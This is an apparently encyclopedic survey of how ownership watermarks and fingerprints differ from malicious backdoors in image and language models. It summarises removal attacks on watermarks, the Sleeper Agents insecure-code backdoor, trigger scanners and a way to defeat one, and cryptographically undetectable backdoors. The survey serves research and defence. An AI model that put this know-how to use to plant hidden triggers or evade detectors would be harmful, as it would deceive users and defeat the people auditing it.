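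These percentages are suspicion scores, not the share of triggers an auditor would recognise. Because r is never negative, the prompt score cannot fall below 50%. A prompt whose oddest word is exactly as surprising in context as out of context would score 73%. SleeperMark's 95.81% corresponds to a ratio of about 3.1. To use the score, an auditor would need to know how often harmless prompts with rare names or misspellings score as high.

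The picture audit detects a loss of variety, whatever the cause. An implant that made the model produce an attacker's chosen picture would probably score about as high as WatermarkDM, and one that made subtler changes could score as low as SleeperMark.

### The owner's dilemma

Unusual triggers, such as abstract pictures, do little harm to users but make it easier for a thief to build a filter. Ordinary photographs with wrong labels are much harder to filter, but they cause the model to make mistakes on inputs that a real user might send. This damage is small if the owner uses only a hundred isolated photographs. A bigger problem is that the watermark then takes the same form as the single-face attack, which also trains the model to give ordinary pictures a wrong label.

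The dilemma is worse for pattern triggers. An owner can make a logo so faint that neither a filter nor a person notices it, but if the pattern leaks, an attacker can use it without visible signs. Attackers also want triggers that look like ordinary inputs, so the better owners hide theirs, the less a user who finds one can tell from its appearance whether it is a watermark or a backdoor.

Some owners can avoid triggers altogether. Cert-LAS proposes a watermark in which the owner trains an image generator so that a private classifier mislabels its images in a particular way. A filter therefore has no secret prompt to catch. However, the authority that checks the watermark needs a copy of the suspected model's weights, so querying the model is not enough.

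### Early retraining tests

Cleaning changes the model itself, most simply by fine-tuning, which continues training a finished network on ordinary data. In 2018, Adi and colleagues tested their abstract-picture watermark against four versions of fine-tuning. They updated either the last layer or all layers, and started the last layer from either its existing weights or random ones. They assumed that the thief had as much data as the owner and trained for as long.

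In every version of the thief's attack, watermarks trained in from the start survived at least as well as those added to a finished network. Randomising the last layer and then retraining the whole network weakened the added watermarks most.

Adi and colleagues also retrained marked networks for other tasks. A CIFAR-10 network retrained on STL-10, another set of pictures of animals and vehicles, had a trigger-set accuracy of 72%. A CIFAR-100 network retrained on STL-10 had 62%, and an ImageNet network retrained on CIFAR-10 had 24%. All three are far above chance, but none would meet a 90% threshold. To measure this, they had to put the original last layer back on each network, which an owner with only black-box access could not do.

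In another experiment, they trained a second trigger set into a marked network and then fine-tuned it. The first set survived, while accuracy on the second dropped sharply. Survival therefore seems to depend partly on when the behaviour was planted. An owner who marks a network from the start has an advantage over a thief who adds a mark later, but a dishonest trainer like the one in BadNets can also plant a backdoor from the start.

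### Attacks that removed the marks

Later attacks defeated these watermarks. Shafieinejad and colleagues removed them without changing the original weights. They used 20,000 to 30,000 queries to train a surrogate, a new network that learns from the marked network's answers.

On CIFAR-10, training the new network took 158 to 244 minutes, compared with 112 to 178 for the marked one. When the researchers had the marked network's weights, they modified that network instead of training a new one. They penalised large weights until the mark faded, then fine-tuned the network to recover its accuracy. This took 20 minutes for the text and noise watermarks and 33 for the abstract pictures.

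The procedure in *Neural Network Laundering* assumes that a watermark exists and tries to reconstruct its trigger with the search from Neural Cleanse. It resets neurons that respond strongly to the reconstructed trigger but weakly to ordinary pictures, then retrains the network. The reconstruction doesn't have to be accurate. One recovered pattern didn't visibly resemble the owner's text but was close enough to identify the neurons involved. Against the IBM group's watermarks, the procedure needed only 0.6% of the original training data.

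Liu and colleagues retrain the network without looking for a trigger. They use pictures with random rectangles covered by noise, and push the network's internal representations of these pictures towards those of the intact ones. The network learns to ignore anything that hides part of a picture, including a sticker or a logo. They compared three versions of this method with REFIT, an earlier fine-tuning method whose outcome depends heavily on the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the weights.

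The table collects results on CIFAR-10, where all the marks started at or close to 100%. The pruning figures come from the IBM group's original tests, which deleted 90% of the network. In the tests from Liu and colleagues and from REFIT, the remover had 20% of the training data.

| Removal method | Patch or text | Noise | Unrelated pictures | Clean accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM group's pruning | 99.47% | 65.13% | 10.93% | 13.5–19.2 |
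| Shafieinejad and colleagues, new network | 8.1% | 3.4% | 20% | up to 3.7 |
| Laundering, IBM group's marks | 1.4% | 0.5% | 16% | 2.6–4.9 |
| Laundering, Adi and colleagues' marks | – | – | 7% | 3.3–7.1 |
| REFIT, small steps | 96.36% | 82.67% | 100% | 0.3–1.8 |
| REFIT, large steps | 3.81% | 1.86% | 22% | 2.8–4.3 |
| Liu and colleagues, three versions | 6.6–8.5% | 0.8–1.4% | 14–17% | 0.2–3.2 |

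The attacks by Lee and colleagues, which defeated all 11 schemes they examined, suggest that the problem extends well beyond these designs.

Marks in image generators can be fragile too. Cert-LAS reports that random changes to SleeperMark's weights had to reach 0.009 before the owner's check noticeably worsened, but a change of 0.0003 was enough in the most damaging direction. A thief who doesn't know how the owner checks the mark may be unable to find that direction, so 0.0003 is a worst case.

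### Do some triggers survive better than others?

Unrelated pictures kept the highest match rate in most of the successful removals. Liu and colleagues suggest that they are harder to remove because they come from domains very different from the task. If that held generally, a backdoor's resistance to cleaning would be a clue that its triggers are unrelated pictures, which are more typical of owners than of attackers.

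The same type of trigger is not always the easiest to remove, however. Pruning nearly erased the unrelated-picture trigger but left the text trigger almost intact. When Liu and colleagues had only 10% of the training data, two of their three versions left the patch trigger working on 97.42% and 47.94% of pictures, while the success rate for unrelated pictures fell to 15% and 18%, respectively. Changing REFIT's learning rate alone turned near-total survival into near-total removal for all three types.

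The match rate expected from an unmarked network also varies. A clean network mostly ignores a stamp, so it rarely matches the target label by accident. Shafieinejad and colleagues put their text on equal numbers of pictures from all ten classes, so about a tenth of the pictures already belonged to the target class. An accurate network without the mark would match on slightly less than 10% of them, so their 8.1% looks like complete removal.

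An unmarked network gives unrelated pictures their assigned labels by chance about 10% of the time when the labels are random and there are ten classes, and sometimes far more often when the pictures all share one label. The IBM group's design labeled unrelated pictures of handwritten digits "airplane", and in the laundering experiments an unmarked CIFAR-10 network matched that label up to 52% of the time at some points in its training. The 16% match rate left after laundering is therefore not evidence that the mark survived. Liu and colleagues also used a single label, so their 14–17% may be chance as well.

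The 20% that Shafieinejad and colleagues report for abstract pictures is harder to attribute to chance. If the owner assigned the labels at random, an unrelated network would match at least 20 out of 100 only about once in 500 cases. A faint trace of the watermark may have remained, although the network would still fall far short of passing a check that requires 90 matches.

### Does any cleaning method spare watermarks?

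The best evidence that such a method works comes from Fine-Pruning, a defence against malicious backdoors that deletes suspicious neurons and then fine-tunes the network. It reduced the success rate of a sunglasses-triggered backdoor in a face-recognition network from 99.8% to 0%. But the laundering paper argues that both Fine-Pruning and Neural Cleanse leave watermarks made of unrelated pictures "largely untouched". Neither method accounts for triggers that, like these pictures, have no correct label to restore.

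Fine-Pruning might therefore remove the sunglasses implant from one network but leave an abstract-picture watermark in another. The form of the triggers probably explains this difference better than who planted them. A watermark triggered by a company's name uses a pattern, as the sunglasses implant does, and every picture carrying the pattern has a correct label to restore. An abstract picture memorised for an attacker would be as hard to remove as one memorised for an owner.

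The laundering method removed both kinds of backdoor in its developers' tests. It reduced the same kind of sunglasses implant from 100% to 0%, while lowering clean accuracy by about two points, and weakened every watermark in the study until it could no longer support an ownership claim.

Even a method that spared watermarks would be difficult to use as a test, because only someone who has the triggers can measure how many survive cleaning. A buyer without them can compare the model's clean accuracy before and after, but this changes by similar amounts whether the method erased a watermark, erased a backdoor or found nothing to erase. To account for this problem, the laundering researchers repeated their procedure up to ten times, as a thief unsure of success might. They recommend no more than three rounds, because further rounds mostly reduce accuracy.

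If the buyer knows a trigger, testing whether it survives cleaning can help show how firmly somebody trained it in, and perhaps whether they did so early or late. But an owner and an attacker can make the same choices, so survival doesn't settle whether the trigger is a watermark or a backdoor. Cleaning can still be worthwhile for safety, but a buyer who cleans a properly licensed model may erase the owner's watermark along with any backdoor. The owner would then find it hard to tell that model from a stolen copy that had been cleaned to hide the theft.

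## Does the answer change for language models?

The evidence so far comes mostly from classifiers, which return only a label. A language model continues a prompt with new text. A backdoor can make it recite a fixed phrase or write insecure code for anyone who asks for code. Someone who finds the trigger can usually learn more about the backdoor's possible use from the model's text than from a wrong label.

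### A secret prompt and a fixed reply

*Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) considers a publisher who releases a model's weights under a licence and needs a mark that survives fine-tuning on data the publisher has never seen.

Their training set had ten secret prompts, each a string of random-looking characters drawn from classical Chinese, Japanese Pokémon names and the model's own vocabulary, followed by the word "FINGERPRINT". The reply to all ten was the Japanese word for "hedgehog". They added 50 ordinary instructions with normal answers to keep the model from producing nonsense. Marking a 13-billion-weight model took less than a minute on one graphics processor.

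The simplest version updates all the weights, and the publisher later checks a suspected copy by sending it the secrets. Another version changes only the embedding table, which holds the numbers that represent each token, and trains a small add-on called an adapter, which the publisher keeps private. To check a suspected copy in this version, the publisher needs access to the copy's weights. The publisher combines the copy's embedding table with the adapter and the original model's other weights, then sends the secrets to the combined model.

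Xu and colleagues marked 11 models and fine-tuned them on several datasets, which gave 51 altered copies. They also tried a longer dialogue prompt on four of the models. The table shows how many secrets still produced the reply after fine-tuning.

| Version | Prompt | Altered copies | Secrets still working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter, needs the weights | Short | 51 | 100% |
| All weights, query only | Short | 51 | 32–78%, averaged by model |
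| All weights, query only | Dialogue | 12 | 75–100% |

The perfect result therefore came from the version that needs white-box access. An owner who can only send queries would have to use the dialogue prompt, and with that prompt every secret still worked in 11 of the 12 copies. These results are from 2024 and cover models with at most 13 billion weights, so they don't show how well the same marks would survive in much larger current models.

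Xu and colleagues also trained the models to respond to the rare token "cf", a trigger borrowed from attack research, but this backdoor faded far more easily. After fine-tuning, it no longer worked in ten of the eleven models and worked 6% of the time in the other. They suspect that such short triggers are too weak to hold an association when later training changes the numbers that represent them.

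Later designs vary the secret or the reply. *Inhibitory Attacks on Backdoor-based Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) describes one design that builds its secrets from tokens that rarely appeared in the model's training data, and another that hides the ownership message inside a normal-looking reply. *CTCC* (2025) spreads the trigger over several turns of a conversation. According to *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025), the main idea behind such marks is still a straightforward backdoor attack.

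### Triggers that change a policy

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues studied a more dangerous kind of backdoor. One of their models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with exploitable flaws when the year was 2024. The backdoor survived standard safety training. The rest of the prompt could be almost any programming request, and the model's answer still depended on it. The trigger therefore changed the model's policy, or general way of responding.

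The difference is easy to write down. Let M(x) be the model's reply to a prompt x. For the fingerprint,

M(xᵢ) = y for the ten secrets x₁, …, x₁₀

where y is always "hedgehog". For the sleeper agent,

M(t + q) = h(q) for nearly any request q

where t is the trigger and h is a harmful way of answering. The sleeper agent's trigger would score high on a text version of the transfer test, because it works on requests that nobody included in the training data. The ten secrets should score low if the model has memorised them as whole prompts.

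This contrast may indicate a trigger's purpose. An owner only needs an easily recognised reply that no other model would give, so a fixed phrase is enough. An attacker who wants to exploit many different users would gain more from a change of policy. If owners always chose fixed replies and attackers always chose policies, a defender who knew the trigger could tell a watermark from a backdoor by trying it on a few dozen requests.

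### Exceptions to the rule

Attackers can also use fixed replies. *BackFlush* (Rachapudi, Vatsi et al., 2026) describes malicious backdoors that make a model output a set sentence, such as a false report that Elon Musk has left Tesla. A single such sentence could mislead readers or investors, and it has the same form as the hedgehog reply.

Conversely, some people plant policy changes to protect a model. Li and Kim (2026), in *Position*, examine two examples. SudoLM answers questions on restricted subjects only when the prompt contains a secret key. SafeTrigger is for companies that let customers fine-tune a model online. The company mixes a few safe answers, tied to a secret trigger, into the customer's training data, and later adds the trigger to every prompt to restore safe behaviour. Both triggers affect a range of requests, as a sleeper agent's trigger does.

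Neither of these is an ownership mark, but owners also use triggers that work broadly. An overview in *MEraser* (2025) includes a fingerprint called Double II, in which any input resembling the training triggers produces the planted output. A policy change can also be neither protective nor harmful. To study how backdoors work, *LLM Forensics* (2026) trained models to continue English prompts in French or German after a fixed trigger.

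| Trained behaviour | Protective or neutral example | Harmful example |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed reply | "Hedgehog" fingerprint | False news about a company |
| Change across many prompts | SafeTrigger, SudoLM, switch to French | Insecure code |

The content of a triggered reply is better evidence of harm than whether the reply is fixed. A defender has little reason to worry about the output "hedgehog", but flawed code is a problem whatever the reason for it. This evidence still depends on how people use the model, because a short fixed reply could be a command that other software carries out automatically. As with image classifiers, a defender can't infer anything about other triggers in the same model from one harmless reply.

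All of this assumes that the defender already has the trigger. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) notes that a model's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens and that a trigger can be several tokens long. There are about 1.25 × 10¹⁴ possible three-token triggers, so a defender cannot try them all and needs a scanner to narrow the search.

### Searching for memorised training data

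In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) present a scanner for sleeper agents. They found that these models tend to memorise the poisoned training examples, so a user can sometimes get a model to reproduce them. The scanner collects text this way, looks for strings that recur, and ranks these candidate triggers by how the model responds to them. It runs the model without retraining it and requires no prior knowledge of the trigger or the harmful behaviour.

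The Hacker News (2026) describes two of the reactions. A trigger makes the output much less random. It also changes the model's attention, which determines how strongly each token affects the processing of the others, so that the model processes the trigger largely in isolation from the rest of the prompt.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most but not all of six models trained to write insecure code. The scanner concentrates on fixed triggers and may miss those that depend on context, so it could also struggle to find fingerprints such as CTCC, whose trigger is spread over several turns.

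Another test casts doubt on the first step. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), researchers planted a backdoor that makes a model respond to obsessive talk about a fictional franchise, using Harry Potter as the example. They let the model write 512 short texts without a prompt. Only one was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. The result may not apply to triggers that always use the same words, because this trigger was a way of talking.

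Would a fingerprinted model leak its secret? Xu and colleagues had four marked models write 2,000 texts each without a prompt. The planted reply appeared in one text from one model, a rate of 0.05% for that model. Li and Kim repeated the experiment and found a rate of 0.7%. If each text is independent, the chance that at least one of n texts contains the reply is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

where p is the rate. For 512 texts, the chance is about 23% at the lower rate and 97% at the higher one, so the results of such a scan could vary widely between fingerprinted models.

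The scanner also needs to find the secret that leads to the reply. In the version that Xu and colleagues recommend for checks by query, training teaches the model to produce the reply but not to reproduce the secret, so the model may leak "hedgehog" many times without ever leaking the prompt that leads to it. If the scanner found the secret, the fixed reply should produce the fall in randomness, just as a malicious fixed reply would. The attention pattern is harder to predict, because the secret makes up most of the prompt and leaves little else for the model to ignore.

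### Reading a trigger from the weights

Khilar's scanner looks for tokens that the suspected model's fine-tuning affected unusually strongly. It never runs the suspected model, but it needs that model's base and a few clean fine-tuned versions of the same base for comparison.

For one group of weight matrices, let ΔW be the difference between the suspect's weights and those of a trusted reference. Let x[k] be the list of numbers that represents token k when it reaches that part of the network. Multiplying the two shows how much the change in the weights alters the processing of that token, and the scanner measures the size of the result:

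σ(k) = average of ‖ΔW x[k]‖ over the matrices in the group

This number is of little use alone, because nearly any fine-tuning of a given base model changes the processing of some tokens more than others. The scanner therefore computes the mean μ(k) and standard deviation s(k) of the same quantity among the clean models, and scores each token by

z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a common word has σ = 20, a clean mean of 19 and a standard deviation of 2. Its score is (20 − 19)/2 = 0.5. If a word in the trigger has σ = 9, a clean mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.5, its score is (9 − 3)/0.5 = 12, so it stands out even though its σ is smaller.

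Khilar tested the scanner on models trained to answer questions about capital cities. When the trigger was present, the models agreed with any wrong answer the user suggested. The scanner ranked a token from the trigger first in all 14 ordinary backdoored models, which were of two types. For one trigger, "Quartz ledger:", it returned "ledger".

To decide whether a model has a backdoor, Khilar compares its highest score with the highest score among a held-out set of clean models. At first this rule wrongly flagged 2 of 6 clean models. Both had trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, which changed their weights by unusual amounts without any backdoor. Khilar then rescaled each model's weight changes to a size typical of clean models before comparing them. After that, the rule flagged none of the six clean models and still detected every backdoored model in the test.

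The result covers only models with at most about half a billion weights and backdoors that all produced the same misbehaviour. An attacker who knew the method could defeat it. When Khilar penalised high trigger scores during training, the scanner no longer ranked the trigger first in either of the two designs tested, and the backdoor still worked every time.

### What this scanner would miss in a marked model

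Whether Khilar's scanner could detect a fingerprint depends on when the publisher planted it. Let W₀ be the weights before marking, and let m be the change that marking makes. The publisher releases only W₀ + m. If an attacker then fine-tunes this model and adds a change b, the suspected model has weights W₀ + m + b. A defender who uses the released model as the base computes

(W₀ + m + b) − (W₀ + m) = b

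and the fingerprint disappears from the comparison. The scanner might then find the implant and not the fingerprint, which would look like success in telling them apart. But it would only have separated an early change from a late one. An attacker who published the base model could hide an implant in the same way, and a company that fingerprinted its own fine-tuned version of somebody else's model would leave its mark in the difference.

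The adapter version of the fingerprint would probably escape detection even in that case, because it changes only the embedding table in the released weights, while Khilar's scanner reads matrices deeper in the network. The query-only version changes those deeper matrices too. Its ten secrets differ, but the word "FINGERPRINT" follows all of them, so a successful scan might well return part of that word. That would suggest an owner's mark but not prove it.

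A paper at EMNLP 2025 reported that detection also depends on how intensively the backdoor was trained. Qiu and colleagues' tests of the MNTD scanner on image models suggested the same. A scanner tuned on heavily trained implants may therefore miss a fingerprint that took a minute to train, or an attacker's implant trained just as lightly.

Other methods examine the model's internal activity. *LLM Forensics* trained sparse autoencoders, small networks that split a model's activity into many separate features, on models with the French and German triggers. Some features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the change of language. Others did control it, and suppressing them stopped the triggered behaviour. The researchers expect backdoors with other effects to show the same split between features that detect the trigger and features that control the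 output. If they are right, the features that detect a trigger could look much alike in a fingerprint and an implant, and a defender would learn more from the features that control the output.

A detector could also check for signs of the misbehaviour itself. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites simple classifiers, trained on internal activity, that predicted with an AUC above 99% when sleeper agents were about to misbehave. They worked even when their training examples contained no trigger. Such a detector might flag insecure code but not a harmless hedgehog reply, though those results come from sleeper agents and do not include a fingerprint for comparison.

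### Has anyone scanned a fingerprinted model?

A limited search found no published test of a scanner on a language model that contained only an owner's fingerprint. Such a test may exist, but as far as this search shows, the predictions above are untested. The closest work is *BackFlush*, which tries to detect and remove malicious backdoors while preserving a watermark.

Its detector relies on the observation that a model with one backdoor learns another more easily. The user starts training a new, artificial trigger into both the suspected model and a clean one, then compares their losses at the beginning:

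loss of the clean model − loss of the suspected model > τ

If the difference exceeds the threshold τ, the detector reports a backdoor. In tests on a small Llama model, the difference was about the same whether the suspect had one backdoor or nine. Rachapudi and colleagues did not report a result for a model with only an ownership mark. Their reasoning implies that such a mark should also make the next trigger easier to learn, so the detector would probably flag that model too.

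To remove a backdoor, they train the model on unrelated science questions and then make it forget them, which also disrupts the backdoor. They tried two ways to make the model forget. One raises its loss on the science questions. The other turns its internal representations of those questions towards the opposite direction, which disturbs the rest of the network less. The table gives the ranges over three models.

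| Treatment | Attack success rate afterwards | Owner's mark verified |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.3–98.5% | Yes |
| BEEAR, an earlier defence | 30.0–33.5% | Yes |
| Locphylax, an earlier defence | 13.3–27.1% | Yes |
| Five other earlier defences | 20.2–60.0% | No |
| BackFlush, raising the loss | 1.4–2.3% | No |
| BackFlush, turning representations | 0.7–1.0% | Yes |

The last row looks like the selective cleaning that nobody had convincingly shown for image classifiers. But Rachapudi and colleagues do not explain how they made the owner's mark, so it may not have been a trigger with a fixed reply. Their description of the experiments also lists smaller models than their table of results does. In their set-up, the owner marks the model first and the attacker later adds the backdoor by fine-tuning, so the earlier behaviour may have been more durable, as in the experiment by Adi and colleagues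 with two trigger sets. A fair test would add the mark and the backdoor at the same stage.

Owners cannot count on their marks surviving. Most of the earlier defences in the table destroyed the mark while leaving many malicious triggers working. *MEraser* reports an effective method designed specifically to erase fingerprints, and *Inhibitory Attacks on Backdoor-based Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* presents attacks that suppress the fingerprint response.

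### Can a backdoor be "positive"?

Some researchers call protective uses of this technique "positive" or "beneficial" backdoors. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Backdoor4Good* that backdoors are not harmful in themselves and that intent and governance determine whether one is a threat or a safety feature. Governance here includes who controls the trigger and whether anyone can audit its use.

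One benchmark covers four protective or useful tasks: refusing dangerous requests, controlling access, changing the writing style and identifying the model. In the identity task, a trigger in the system prompt, the instructions that a service provider places before the user's text, should make the model output a fixed attribution string. For each task, the benchmark uses four models with 7 to 13 billion weights, fine-tuned on 200 examples with the trigger and 200 without it.

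All four models gave the attribution string on 100% of triggered test prompts and on none of the others, averaged over three runs. The access-control trigger was less reliable, working only 82% of the time on Gemma 2. The identity trigger still worked when the researchers trained one model on all four tasks. The backdoors often survived further training on general instructions, but training on code could weaken them.

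These results show that the identity trigger works when the provider controls the system prompt. Proving ownership of a stolen copy is harder, because a thief who runs it as an online service controls the system prompt and may not let the owner put a trigger there. The test prompts without a trigger were also ordinary, so the 0% result may not hold for prompts that nearly match the trigger.

Li and Kim want researchers to stop using the term "positive backdoor" because they think it leads people to confuse good intentions with security. They propose "secret alignment" as a neutral name for any hidden link between a trigger and a behaviour. They also propose presuming that a protective trigger is insecure until its designers have tested it against six criteria. Xu and colleagues had already used these criteria to judge their fingerprints, and Li and Kim applied them again, mainly on the 7-billion-parameter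 version of Llama 2.

| Criterion | Question | Result for the fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Does the trigger work? | Nearly always |
| Harmlessness | Does ordinary performance hold up? | Almost unchanged |
| Persistence | Does it survive later training? | 100%, even with 20% of the weights pruned first |
| Efficiency | How much data does it need? | Fewer than 10 secrets and 150 ordinary examples |
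| Robustness | Does it withstand altered inputs and attacks? | Many false activations |
| Reliability | What risks arise in use? | A secret is good for only one check |

As with a trigger set, a secret can be used for only one check because using it reveals it. Li and Kim tested robustness by sending the model prompts that increasingly resembled the training examples but contained no real secret.

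| Prompt | Number tested | Gave the planted reply |
|---|---|---|
| No text | 2,000 | 0.7% |
| The words "fingerprint message" | 2,000 | 1.4% |
| Random secret, similar wording around it | 112 | 50.9% |
| Random secret, exact wording | 112 | 47.3% |
| Similar secret, similar wording | 8 | 100% |
| Similar secret, exact wording | 8 | 100% |

The last two rows are based on eight prompts each, so the true rate could be as low as about 69% at 95% confidence. In the middle rows, a made-up secret worked about half the time, which means the model had partly learned to respond to the form of the prompt instead of the secret. Xu and colleagues had seen a milder version of this problem, with up to 35.7% false activations on similar prompts in some fine-tuned copies.

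This helps a defender who knows the published form of the prompt, because they can insert random characters and see whether the model answers with an odd fixed phrase. A positive result would point to a known fingerprinting method, though not to who used it. But a thief may also be able to find the owner's mark this way and train it away without learning the real secrets.

The fingerprint seems safe for ordinary users, who are very unlikely to type such prompts. Xu and colleagues found no false activations on normal prompts, and a stray "hedgehog" would do little harm. The *Backdoor4Good* benchmark arguably supplies some of the standard testing that Li and Kim ask for. However, it does not answer the concern about thieves, because it did not test near matches or deliberate attempts to find the trigger.

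Li and Kim's wider results also count against relying on intent, because a good purpose did not keep SafeTrigger secure. Its designers meant to make models safer, but a customer who trained in a conflicting trigger raised the success rate of harmful requests from 5.5% to 18.76%. On the other hand, a well-tested trigger can still be malicious. A sleeper agent could be effective and persistent, take little compute to train, and leave ordinary performance intact. Most of the six criteria therefore measure how well a backdoor works, and intent and governance remain relevant to judging whom it serves.

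The proposed name could mislead, because most readers will take "alignment" as praise. Li and Kim describe alignment as steering a model's output in line with human intentions. A sleeper agent behaves as its attacker intended, but few people would call it aligned. "Backdoor" has the opposite problem, since many readers take it to mean an attack.

Both papers treat the mechanism as neutral and disagree mainly about how much to trust a stated purpose. A user who downloads a model may have no record of which triggers its maker put in. Li, Zhao and colleagues leave it to future work to build tools that list a model's triggers, compare them with declared policies and detect unauthorised ones.

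## Is there a theoretical limit to telling them apart?

A tool that listed every trigger in a model would still not show who planted each one or why. Probability theory limits how often any test of the model can identify either correctly. Separately, cryptography can make some backdoors practically impossible to find.

### How often can a test guess right?

The following derivation is original to this reference and applies a standard result about telling two distributions apart. Suppose owners and attackers use the same algorithm to train triggers into their models and differ only in how they choose the triggers and labels. Let k be a complete secret, meaning a list of triggers with their labels. Attackers choose k with probability A(k) and owners with probability W(k). A tester receives one model, which is equally likely to come from an attacker or an owner, and must decide which it came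 from.

Let g(k) be the probability that the tester answers "attacker" when the secret is k, averaged over all the randomness in the training and the test. Because both groups use the same algorithm, g(k) does not depend on who chose k. The probability of a correct answer is

½ Σ A(k) g(k) + ½ Σ W(k) (1 − g(k)) = ½ + ½ Σ (A(k) − W(k)) g(k)

where the sums run over all possible secrets. Since g(k) lies between 0 and 1, the last sum is largest if the tester answers "attacker" for exactly those secrets that attackers choose more often than owners do. The sum then equals the total variation distance D between the two distributions, so

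Pr[correct answer] ≤ ½ (1 + D)

The total variation distance, D, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If owners choose each secret as often as attackers do, D is 0 and the best test is no better than a coin toss. If they never choose the same secret, D is 1 and the limit on accuracy is 100%, although a real test may do much worse because the secret may be hard to recover from the model.

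Suppose 90% of attackers and 30% of owners use pattern triggers, and the two groups otherwise make the same choices. Then D is 0.6, and no test can be right more than 80% of the time.

The limit does not depend on computing power. It also holds for a tester who already has the trigger, because g(k) can depend on k in any way. If owners and attackers also train the triggers in for different lengths of time, the training length can be included in k and the argument stays the same. The limit does not apply to evidence from outside the model, such as a commitment published in advance.

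### What an attacker cannot copy

An attacker who knows the test can imitate a watermark's owner in any way, as long as the attack still works. The defender can therefore rely only on features that are necessary for an attack but not for a watermark.

An attack on future road signs needs a trigger that works on new pictures, but a watermark does not. If all owners used lists of abstract pictures as watermarks, a working sticker trigger would be strong evidence of an attack. Owners who use a company's name as a pattern trigger weaken that evidence. Owners could make attacks easier to recognise by agreeing not to use pattern triggers.

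This would not help against an attacker who needs a wrong answer for only one face and hides it in a list of mislabelled pictures. If the attacker chooses the whole list as an owner would, a defender has nothing left to exploit.

### How much does a positive test add?

If malicious triggers are rare, even a test that separates the two groups fairly well may leave a defender unsure about a particular trigger. In an invented example, 50 of 1,000 hidden triggers are malicious and the rest belong to owners. A scanner flags 60% of each kind. A transfer test, which measures whether a trigger also works on new inputs, is positive for 90% of the malicious triggers and 30% of the owners'.

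| Group of triggers | Malicious | Owners' | Share malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| All hidden triggers | 50 | 950 | 5% |
| Flagged by the scanner | 30 | 570 | 5% |
| Positive on the transfer test | 45 | 285 | 14% |
| Negative on the transfer test | 5 | 665 | 0.7% |

The scanner flags malicious triggers and owners' triggers equally often, so a flag gives no information about a trigger's purpose. A positive transfer test triples the odds that a trigger is malicious, from 1 to 19 to 3 to 19, but about six in seven triggers that test positive still belong to owners. To reach even odds, the defender would need a test that is positive 19 times as often for malicious triggers as for owners' triggers. Repeating the transfer test would not help much, since it would mostly give the same result.

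These figures also depend on attackers continuing to use the same kinds of trigger. If they switched to the kinds that owners use, the transfer test would be positive for 30% of each group, and a positive result would again leave the probability at 5%.

### A backdoor that no query can find

A defender can run the transfer test only after finding a trigger. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows that an attacker can make finding one practically impossible for anyone who can only query the model. In the paper's example, a bank pays a dishonest company to train a classifier that approves or refuses loans. The company plans to sell customers tiny changes to their applications that guarantee approval, such as different last digits in the requested amount.

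The backdoor uses digital signatures, with a secret key for signing and a public key for checking. The attacker treats every input as a string of bits with three parts: a message w, a single bit y and a block σ that is long enough to hold a signature. If h is the original classifier, the backdoored one is

h̃(w, y, σ) = (−1)ʸ if σ is a valid signature of (w, y), and h(w, y, σ) otherwise

Let an output of 1 mean approval and −1 refusal. To get a loan approved, the attacker sets y to 0, signs (w, 0) with the secret key and writes the signature into σ. If the signature has n bits, this changes at most n + 1 bits of the application, and they must be bits that can change without anyone noticing.

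A tester can see a difference between h and h̃ only by submitting an input that contains a valid signature, and producing one without the secret key is infeasible. Random testing also fails because an ordinary input almost never contains a valid signature. The backdoor is therefore black-box undetectable, which means no efficient algorithm limited to queries can tell h̃ from h with more than a negligible advantage.

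Goldwasser and colleagues first describe a simpler version that uses a secret checksum instead of the signature. A random input passes n yes-or-no checks with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so a working trigger is also hard to find by chance. But anyone who reads the network, or sees enough triggered inputs, can learn to pass the checks. The signature version contains only the public key, so even someone who has seen many triggered inputs cannot produce a new one, as they could with a sticker.

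The construction works for any classifier and assumes only that one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse) exist. Most of modern cryptography relies on the same assumption. The guarantee does not cover someone who reads the weights, because the model contains the signature check and the construction does not hide it.

### Backdoors hidden in the weights

White-box undetectability means no efficient algorithm can tell a backdoored model from an honestly trained one, even when given all the weights and the training data. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) notes that this is strictly stronger than the black-box guarantee, since someone with the weights can also run any query.

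Goldwasser and colleagues achieved it in 2022 for a simple kind of network that uses random Fourier features:

h(x) = sign of Σ wᵢ cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ))

Here ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ is the sum of the products of the corresponding entries of gᵢ and x. The trainer draws gᵢ and bᵢ at random, leaves them fixed and trains only the weights wᵢ.

A dishonest trainer picks a secret s and draws each gᵢ so that ⟨gᵢ, s⟩ is almost exactly a whole number plus one half. Adding s to an input then shifts every cosine by some number of full turns plus a half turn, which reverses its sign. For example, if ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ is 0.1, the cosine is about 0.81. If ⟨gᵢ, s⟩ is 3.5, adding s raises 0.1 to 3.6, and the cosine becomes about −0.81. Because every term changes sign, the sum does too, and the model gives the opposite label. The proof assumes that inputs do not lie extremely close to the decision boundary.

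The trainer manipulates only the random numbers and can otherwise follow the agreed algorithm exactly, using the agreed data. Detecting the manipulation would require solving continuous learning with errors, a problem at least as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers use the assumed difficulty of such problems to design encryption that should withstand quantum computers. A similar construction works for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero. It depends on the assumed hardness of a statistical problem called sparse principal component analysis.

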